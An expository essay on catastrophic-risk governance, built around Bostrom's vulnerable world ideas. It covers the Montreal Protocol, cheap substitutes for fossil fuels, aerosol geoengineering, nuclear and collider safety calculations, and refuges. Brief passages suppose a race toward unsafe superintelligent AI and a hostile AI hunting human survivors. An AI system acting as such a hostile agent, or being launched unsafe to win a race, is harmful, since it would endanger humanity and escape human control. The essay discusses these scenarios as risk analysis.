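Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989 and to halve that use within about ten years. It also froze the use of halons, bromine compounds found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little had ten extra years to comply. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, which gave producers a commercial reason to join.

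The treaty was easy to tighten. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Two years later they gave industrial countries an earlier deadline of 1996. Every country has ratified the treaty. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the 2009 simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected it to work so well.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels in 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The hole still varies with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years and attributes its size to a strong ring of polar winds.

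The treaty also has a loophole for ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use to make other products. Negotiators left this use unlimited because they expected production to decline and very little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent of the chemicals escape instead of the expected 0.5 percent. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

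### Was it the chemistry or the diplomacy?

Technology might have been nearly enough to replace CFCs in spray cans, because many manufacturers could switch to propellants such as butane, which were cheaper, though flammable. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as the treaty talks gained momentum. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them voluntarily.

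The threat of regulation therefore helped produce the technology, which then made stricter rules affordable. Some companies even saved money. The electronics company Nortel spent about $1 million on new ways to clean circuit boards and saved about $4 million on solvents and waste disposal.

The benefits were also so large that some countries had a reason to act alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion over the long term. If the country made the same cuts alone, Americans would still gain about $1.4 trillion, or $65 for every dollar spent, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The benefit estimate depends heavily on how economists value lives saved many decades later, but even if it were ten times too high, acting alone would have been worthwhile.

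Most shared harms are less favorable cases. Suppose a cleaner product prevents $100 of damage worldwide. Whether anyone has a reason to adopt it alone depends on its extra cost and their share of the damage it prevents.

| Extra cost of the cleaner product | Who gains by switching without an agreement |
|---|---|
| $50 | Nobody, although the world as a whole would gain $50 |
| $10 | A country that suffers 20 percent of the damage |
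| $1 | Also a country that suffers 2 percent of the damage |
| Less than zero | Every buyer |

As the extra cost falls, solving the problem takes less cooperation. In the last row, governments don't even need to care about it. Cheap substitutes are therefore an attractive defense for the d/acc program, since they protect people without giving anyone more power.

A substitute can cause its own slow harm, though. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments had to negotiate again, and in 2016 they agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on an amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified it, and it should avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

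### The same approach to the climate

Climate diplomacy has achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so a treaty that halved their use within ten years would have required far more of governments than the Montreal Protocol did. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

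The outlook has nevertheless improved. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that the world was typically forecast to warm by 3 to 4.5 degrees between 2000 and 2100 if nobody did much to reduce emissions. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8 degrees under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 if countries kept all their pledges. It measures from preindustrial times, so 2.8 degrees amounts to about 2 degrees of warming after 2000.

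Much of the hope comes from cheaper equipment. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The research firm BloombergNEF found that battery pack prices fell by about 93 percent between 2010 and 2025, to $108 per kilowatt-hour. Solar panels have become roughly 20 percent cheaper each time the total number ever produced has doubled, and ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89 percent. Early buyers therefore made panels cheaper for later ones. Many of these early buyers bought only because governments such as Germany's paid them to, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded production enormously.

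In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, equal to more than a third of the generating capacity on its grid. Families and factory owners bought them because their electricity was expensive and unreliable. No treaty required them to, and they would have had the same reason to buy panels if carbon dioxide were harmless.

Low prices alone won't end emissions, however. A new solar farm may cost less than a new coal plant but more than running an existing one. Solar power also produces less in long, dark winters, and it does little about emissions from cattle or from the chemical reactions used to make cement. As people buy less oil, its price may fall, which leads others to use more. Warming is roughly proportional to total emissions over time, so stopping it requires bringing net emissions close to zero. The last cuts may need taxes or bans even if the first ones pay for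 themselves.

Cheap solar power shows that a substitute can appear even for fossil fuels, which are among the world's most useful products. Bostrom designed his scenario to rule out such an easy solution by supposing that clean energy could be much more expensive than it is in reality.

### A remedy that one country could impose

If emissions don't fall fast enough, governments could try to cool the planet directly. The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulfur dioxide about 20 kilometers up. The gas turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it sent sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

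Wake Smith, who studies the economics of aerosol cooling, estimated in 2020 that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. About twenty countries spend more than that on their armed forces. Each country is tempted to leave emissions cuts to others, but the country that wants the most cooling could use aerosols to choose the temperature for everyone. If India wanted to cool the world by a degree after a deadly heat wave and Russia wanted no cooling, Russia could object, threaten the aircraft or release gases to warm the planet again. A remedy for a Type-2b vulnerability could then start a conflict between nuclear powers.

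The cooling would last only as long as the flights, because the droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. If a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft, much of the warming that the droplets had masked would return within a decade or two. Several countries could keep aircraft ready to take over, but a disaster that grounded them all would lead to a second. Aerosols also would not remove the carbon dioxide that acidifies the oceans. They could slow the recovery of the ozone layer, a risk that NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists among its subjects.

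So far the activity has been small. An American startup, Make Sunsets, released sulfur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, and in 2023 the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. Harvard researchers gave up a planned outdoor experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025 the company Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, and a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor tests. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity treaty discourages large-scale use, but it isn't binding, and the United States never joined the treaty. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, gives European policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 to test how they would handle decisions about aerosols.

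Bostrom warns against developing any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals change the climate drastically. Aerosol injection would not let them do this, because it requires a fleet of special aircraft and millions of tonnes of material. Other countries would almost certainly notice, which gives governments time to negotiate. They would do better to agree early, before any of them is desperate, on who may decide to use it.

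### Why nobody has to watch everyone

Slow harms rarely require the constant surveillance that an easily made bomb might. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so the authorities can fine polluters afterward. They can also tolerate some cheating. If 5 percent of people ignore a ban on a harmful product and use as much as before, the ban still prevents 95 percent of the harm. But a pathogen could kill everyone even if only 5 percent of attempts to release it succeed.

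Scientists caught a large violation of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where some companies were using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped to about the earlier level. The evidence came from air samples and weather records, so nobody had to monitor homes. But the drop in emissions depended on China's willingness to enforce the rule.

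Bostrom's exception is a scenario he calls "runaway mob". A mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and each new member makes it more frightening to the next person. People join for an ordinary reason, to stay alive, so *X* is enormous. Fining people afterward doesn't work if the mob has already grown stronger than the courts. Suppose the mob starts with 10 people and doubles every day, and the police can handle at most 1,000. The police have to act within six days, and by the tenth day they face more than 10,000 people.

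Real mobs usually stop growing when they run out of nearby recruits or meet an army, but new technology could let them spread further. Bostrom imagines a system of digital payments and incentives that makes criminal organizations much easier to expand. Many states already struggle to control organized crime, and he thinks stopping such an invention might take unprecedented powers of surveillance and social control.

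## What can be done about a technology whose danger nobody sees?

Deterrence and fines don't help when nobody knows that a technology is dangerous. People have to discover the danger through calculation or small trials before they use the technology on a scale that could cause a disaster. Physicists have checked at least twice whether their work might destroy the Earth, once for the atomic bomb and again for particle colliders. Nothing suggests that they reached the wrong conclusion either time, but one of the collider arguments contained a flaw that went unnoticed for five years.

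### Could an atomic bomb set the air on fire?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they would need experiments to rule it out. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

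Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, but in extremely hot air some would collide hard enough to fuse. Each fusion releases energy, which heats the surrounding air and could cause more fusions. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The air also expands, which cools it further. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it.

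In a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast heated air would gain energy from nitrogen fusion with how fast it would lose energy. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion released the largest possible amount of energy. Even so, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where the air lost 1.6 times as much energy as it gained.

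No bomb could heat enough air to anything like that temperature. The fastest fragments from the fusions would travel about 57 meters before stopping, so a much smaller fireball would leak too much of its energy. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for "Pacing the Frontier"*, a 2026 essay that works through the report, estimates that heating a ball of air that size would take about 100 million times the energy of the first bomb. In a larger fireball, electrons would also pass energy to the escaping X-rays, increasing the losses.

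The report still ended by leaving open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. It was finished in August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 16, 1945. The decision to go ahead with Trinity must have rested on earlier calculations, and it's unclear how closely the report follows them.

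Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for the purpose. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. If the true rate is at most half the assumed one, the smallest margin rises from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

Bethe (1946) had given a separate argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air around a bomb reached about a million degrees, whereas the centers of ordinary stars are at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and even at their higher temperatures the reactions take millions of years or more. He admitted that estimates of the temperatures inside stars depended on theory, so he treated this only as supporting evidence.

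### Three in a million?

The popular story that the scientists accepted a small but definite chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Later accounts disagree about the number. Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says he set a limit of three in a million, which is nine times as high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the lower number amounts to about 770 expected deaths and the higher to 6,900.

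Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations and so had gone on worrying. Bethe's account is more convincing, because the 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, which doesn't produce odds. But "no chance whatever" is too strong if the calculation could be wrong.

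### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6 and thought the yield could be anywhere from 4 to 8.

The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium. The designers assumed the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But very fast neutrons also produce tritium from lithium-7, and each of these reactions releases another neutron. Lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

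The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, as well as American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the physicists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about igniting the atmosphere. They underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of 2.5. An error of that size would have eliminated the nitrogen report's safety margin, which was a factor of 1.6. It would hardly have mattered for the Trinity bomb, whose energy was 100 million times too small to ignite the atmosphere. Large margins protect against ordinary mistakes, but they offer less protection when scientists have left out a whole process, because nobody knows in advance how large its effect will be.

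### How far to trust a risk of one in a billion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand risk of disaster if it is. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

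| Stated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

Making the argument more reliable matters far more than lowering the stated risk from a billionth to a trillionth, which makes almost no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of a later collider, has spoken of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

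Serious flaws are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Castle Bravo's designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he could not have allowed for the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered.

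The hardest number to choose is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a mistake in a safety report doesn't mean disaster is likely. If the reader in the example set this risk at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use.

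Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper, saying that even someone who is 90 percent sure the paper is wrong should raise a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

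### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged one would repel nuclei and be harmless.

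According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory's director appointed four physicists to investigate. Their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that a strange-matter disaster would require four unlikely things: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to pose a danger, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge.

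Similar collisions had also occurred naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying it. The physicists expected only about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions during RHIC's lifetime.

The comparison is inexact because a strangelet created on the Moon would be moving very fast and might break up before it could do any harm, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. Another group therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into new stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. Supernovas are rare enough to put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year. But a strangelet that lasted long enough to destroy the Earth might still decay before it reached a star, in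 which case we couldn't infer the risk from how rare supernovas are.

Jaffe and colleagues replied that no limit is possible if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They relied mainly on theory and saw no reason to delay. Kent observed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that the reviewers had changed their position considerably after criticism. They now declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and they admitted that strangelets with unlucky properties could escape every observational limit. Kent's objections did not affect the theoretical arguments.

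The calculation behind the two-in-a-billion figure took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but any observers would find that their planet had survived, however common disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the Earth's age. If disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early, before many disasters could happen. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

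The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it included fallback arguments in case the first was wrong. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, ones created by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. If they were stable and uncharged, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

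Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more analysis before the LHC started. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that a flaw would mean disaster would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The LHC started anyway and has run for years. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, its record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

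### Gambles that look like accidents

Some apparent accidents are really gambles that people take because they have rivals. Bostrom classes these as Type-2a rather than Type-0. In his imaginary history "Castle Bravissimo", the atmosphere could have ignited and the physicists missed it. In another version, they know of a 1 percent chance of ignition and know that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would want to wait, but they might test the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first.

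Rivalry weakens the case for waiting because, if a bomb can ignite the air, it will do so no matter who tests first. Suppose the Americans think there is a 90 percent chance that Germany will test a bomb within ten years, whatever America does. Waiting would then reduce the risk of ignition during that time only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and would probably give Hitler the first bomb. An agreement that both sides trusted would remove the risk until the study was finished.

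People can also misjudge how close a rival is. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead in 1942 because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. The Americans still went ahead with the Trinity test two months after Germany surrendered. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a similar gamble, in which the leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

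### Checking before it's too late

The protections that work against deliberate attacks do little against a danger nobody foresees. Engineers can't build a shield against a process nobody has thought of, and no shield would help if the planet turned into strange matter. Threats of punishment add nothing because the scientists running the experiment already want to survive it, and police looking for malicious people wouldn't find any among them. Refuges could help after some accidents, but only if part of the Earth remained habitable.

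Independent review can help if the reviewers have different methods and interests. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each team then criticize the other's work. They also recommend that other people repeat the calculations. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments are rarely fully independent when physicists with the same training build them on the same theories. Bostrom notes that the people who decide which experiments to fund may have different priorities from the public that pays for them.

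Secrecy makes review harder. The nitrogen report remained classified until 1979, and Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge, said nobody had told him directly why the government wanted the data.

Staged tests help when a small version gives some warning of what a large one would do. Before RHIC opened, physicists looked for strangelets at lower-energy machines at Brookhaven and in Geneva and found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). This was useful evidence because theory suggested that those machines were more likely than RHIC to make strangelets. But if a disaster begins suddenly above some threshold, every test below it will look safe. A test can also cause harm itself, as Castle Bravo did when it revealed the mistake about lithium-7 and poisoned people.

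Delay gives reviewers time, but it is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough. Suppose an invention would save a million lives a year, and ten years of study would show for certain whether it was safe. Ten million people would die because of the wait. If the invention had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, releasing it immediately would cause 82 million expected deaths, so waiting would be better. If the chance were one in a million, the expected deaths would be 8,200, about as many as a delay of just three days would cause. People who also count the loss of future generations would accept a much longer delay.

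Finally, someone outside the project needs the authority to stop it. In early 1946, before the underwater atomic test at Bikini, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned in a letter that the case for running even a slight risk of catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

Reviewers with a veto might be too cautious, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful discovery. Governments could limit this problem by reserving the veto for work that creates conditions with no close natural precedent. Physicists could cite cosmic rays as a precedent for RHIC, as Bethe could cite the stars. Nobody could make a similar argument for mirror bacteria, because there is no sign that they have ever existed on Earth.

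## Would refuges and dispersal save humanity if defense failed?

Refuges might keep humanity from dying out, but they could not prevent civilizational devastation. A hundred refuges with 150 people each would save 15,000 people, or about one in 550,000. If everyone else died, the toll would be more than six times Bostrom's 15 percent threshold for devastation. Refuges matter much more for the stricter version of his hypothesis, which concerns extinction or permanent ruin. Moving people out of cities, as some Americans proposed in the 1940s, could save far more people from bombs, but it would not protect them from famine if harvests failed.

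### What a refuge needs

In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, Jebari (2015) proposes underground refuges for about 150 people each, mostly aged 18 to 40, with provisions for at least a few decades. He chose 150 because that is roughly how many stable relationships one person can maintain. He thinks about 80 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth, citing research suggesting that a similar number founded the population of the Americas.

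Growing food underground would take a lot of power. An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy. If lamps and crops turned 1 percent of the electricity into edible calories, each person would need 10 kilowatts, and 150 people would need 1.5 megawatts. Jebari would use a small nuclear reactor that can run for 30 years without new fuel. Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, which could make the refuge too hot to live in. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) suggests piping the heat into groundwater or building the refuge in ice. It also considers making food chemically, which takes less energy than growing plants but may taste worse.

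The refuge would need residents at all times, because a disease might spread for months before anyone noticed it. Jebari would draft citizens as if for jury duty, replace them about once a year and quarantine each new group for a few weeks. If a disease spreads unnoticed for 90 days and its incubation period is longer than the quarantine, there is a 25 percent chance that the yearly change of residents falls within those 90 days. The disease is much more likely to get into a bunker that people enter only after an alarm.

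Jebari also wants the location to be a state secret, so that desperate or hostile outsiders can't break in. That would be hard to keep secret with a yearly draft, because after 20 years 3,000 people would have lived there.

Existing bunkers fall well short of his design. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population but only 4.5 months of food in its communal bunkers, according to Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). The newest private projects are mostly for the rich. Taylor's *How to survive the apocalypse, according to the world's best doomsday preppers* (2026) mentions reports that Mark Zuckerberg is building a vast shelter in Hawaii with its own food and energy. Developers plan to turn a Cold War bunker in Nova Scotia into a refuge with 50 units, medical services and a spa, according to El Mostrador's *El búnker de la Guerra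 Fría reconvertido en apartamentos de lujo* (2026). Most owners would probably be elsewhere when a disease began to spread unnoticed.

### Islands

Some islands already have millions of people, along with farms, hospitals and universities. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states by location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* later scored islands from 0 to 1, and the same three led with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58.

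During the Covid pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 194 elsewhere, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on where people could best withstand global catastrophes. But this protection depends on closing the borders in time. In 1918 a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about 22 percent of the population, according to *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*. Nearby American Samoa quarantined ships and had no influenza deaths.

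Closing its borders wouldn't protect an island from the cold of a nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could stay in the stratosphere for years, because no rain falls there to wash it out. Boyd and Wilson considered a war that produced 150 million tonnes of smoke, which is close to the worst case. In the crop model they used, food production fell by 99 percent in the United States and 97 percent in China. By their preliminary figures, only five island nations could still grow the 2,200 calories a day each person needed: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

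Australia would have enough left over for another 85 million people. Together the five could feed about 120 million, or 1.5 percent of humanity. A smaller war that produced 27 million tonnes of smoke would be much less severe, reducing American production by 59 percent. One estimate of the smoke from a war between the United States and Russia is about 30 million tonnes.

Some historical evidence suggests that islands stay warmer than continents when less sunlight reaches the ground. After the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia dimmed the sun, large islands generally cooled less than places at the same latitude on the continents, according to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*.

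A modern society needs more than food to keep running. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, having closed its only refinery, and moves almost all its food by truck. It also depends on other countries for tires, lubricating oil, electronics and many spare parts. Boyd and Wilson, who work in New Zealand, think the country could return to something like eighteenth-century farming if trade stopped. Rationing diesel for farms, producing biofuel and stockpiling parts could all help, and would cost much less than an underground city.

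Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place would be resilient to every catastrophe. They rate Australia highest, although its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target. Some of the qualities they look for conflict with each other, since remote countries tend to have little industry and heavily industrialized ones usually depend on trade.

### Food without sunlight

New sources of food could save far more people than refuges. Besides growing edible bacteria on natural gas, people could convert paper mills and breweries to turn wood into sugar. Fungi grow on wood in the dark, and seaweed could still grow quickly in parts of the Pacific. Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops toward the equator. Jehn and colleagues discuss most of these methods, and some of these researchers work for ALLFED, a nonprofit that promotes such foods.

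Unlike refuges, these foods could in principle keep a disaster below Bostrom's threshold. If farms in a severe nuclear winter could feed only 20 percent of humanity, other sources would have to feed another 65 percent, or 5.3 billion people, to keep deaths from hunger below 15 percent. The world's grain stocks, roughly 900 million tonnes, could feed those people for about nine months if none went to animals, after which factories would have to produce the food.

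Nine months is very little time to build an industry of that size, even if governments had already tested the designs. About half of the grain is in China, and frightened governments tend to ban exports. Still, even if new foods fed only one billion people, that would be more than eight times as many as the five island nations could feed.

### Which disasters could people survive?

The table assumes that each measure is ready before the disaster begins.

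| Disaster | Islands | Staffed bunker | Submarine at sea | Food without sunlight | Self-sufficient settlement on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Good if borders close in time | Good | Good for about three months | Helps if farming breaks down | Good |
| Nuclear winter | Good on a few islands | Good with years of food | Food runs out | Could save billions | Good |
| Hostile agent hunting survivors | Poor | Poor unless nobody finds it | Poor after a few months | No help | Poor |
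| Permanently contaminated environment | Poor | Good while filters and indoor farms work | Food runs out | Could feed people in shelters | Good |
| Chain reaction that consumes the planet | None | None | None | None | Possible |

Submarines are the only refuges that governments already keep staffed and hidden. An American nuclear submarine can keep a crew of more than 100 underwater for over 90 days. Its reactor can supply power, oxygen and fresh water for years, so food is the main limit. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, consider converted submarines very cost-effective refuges. But the crews are still mostly men, and few of them know how to farm.

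Contamination could last much longer than any patrol. Szilard warned in 1950 that a nuclear bomb with a cobalt casing could spread radioactive cobalt-60 around the world. Its radioactivity halves every 5.3 years, so after 53 years about a thousandth would remain. Jebari estimates that the affected land would stay lethal for about 60 years. No country is known to have built such a bomb, and Beckstead doubts that it could spread its fallout evenly enough to kill everyone.

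Unlike radioactive cobalt, mirror bacteria would not decay over time. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000* proposes an inflatable shelter with two rooms, an airlock and filtered air. The target in a later version of the plan, *Last Line of Defense*, is to let in only one in 100 trillion outside particles. Four filters in a row could meet that target if each let through one particle in 10,000 and no air leaked around them. The people inside would still need food and spare parts for the rest of their lives. The plan's main author thinks most effort should go into prevention for now.

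Staying hidden matters more than thick walls against an enemy that hunts survivors, such as a hostile AI. If the enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding a refuge each year, the refuge has a 4 percent chance of staying hidden for 30 years. Survivors who come out to farm would be easier to find.

If an accident turned the Earth into strange matter, only people who lived elsewhere could survive. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, would probably kill them too, because it would spread at almost the speed of light.

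### Refuges that fail together

If two refuges each have a 50 percent chance of surviving and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is 75 percent. If whatever destroys one always destroys the other, that chance stays at 50 percent, the same as with a single refuge.

Most cases fall in between. In the table below, each refuge always has a 50 percent chance of surviving, but a growing share of the risk comes from disasters that would destroy all of them at once.

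| Chance of a disaster that destroys every refuge | At least one of 2 survives | At least one of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 69 percent | 80 percent |
| 40 percent | 58 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

In the third row, eight more refuges add only 2 percentage points. A refuge of a different kind would add more, because it might survive what destroys the others. Jebari draws the same conclusion from engineering, where safety barriers should be as different from one another as possible.

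Refuges can share a weakness even when they are far apart. Australia and New Zealand depend on trade, so a collapse of shipping would hurt both. Ten bunkers might use filters from the same factory, or follow the same mistaken instructions about when to open the doors. An intelligent enemy that found one refuge could use the same method to look for the rest.

Planners can sometimes make two refuges less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. A disease that spreads unnoticed for 90 days may enter both refuges with new residents if they change residents on the same day, but it can't if the changes are six months apart.

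### Would humanity survive without them?

Beckstead doubts that special refuges would add much. A refuge would make the difference only if the people inside survived a catastrophe and could help civilization recover when nobody outside could. He thinks few disasters meet both conditions. Strange matter or a hostile AI would be "overkill", because it would kill the people in the refuge too. Other disasters would leave so many survivors that a refuge would hardly matter.

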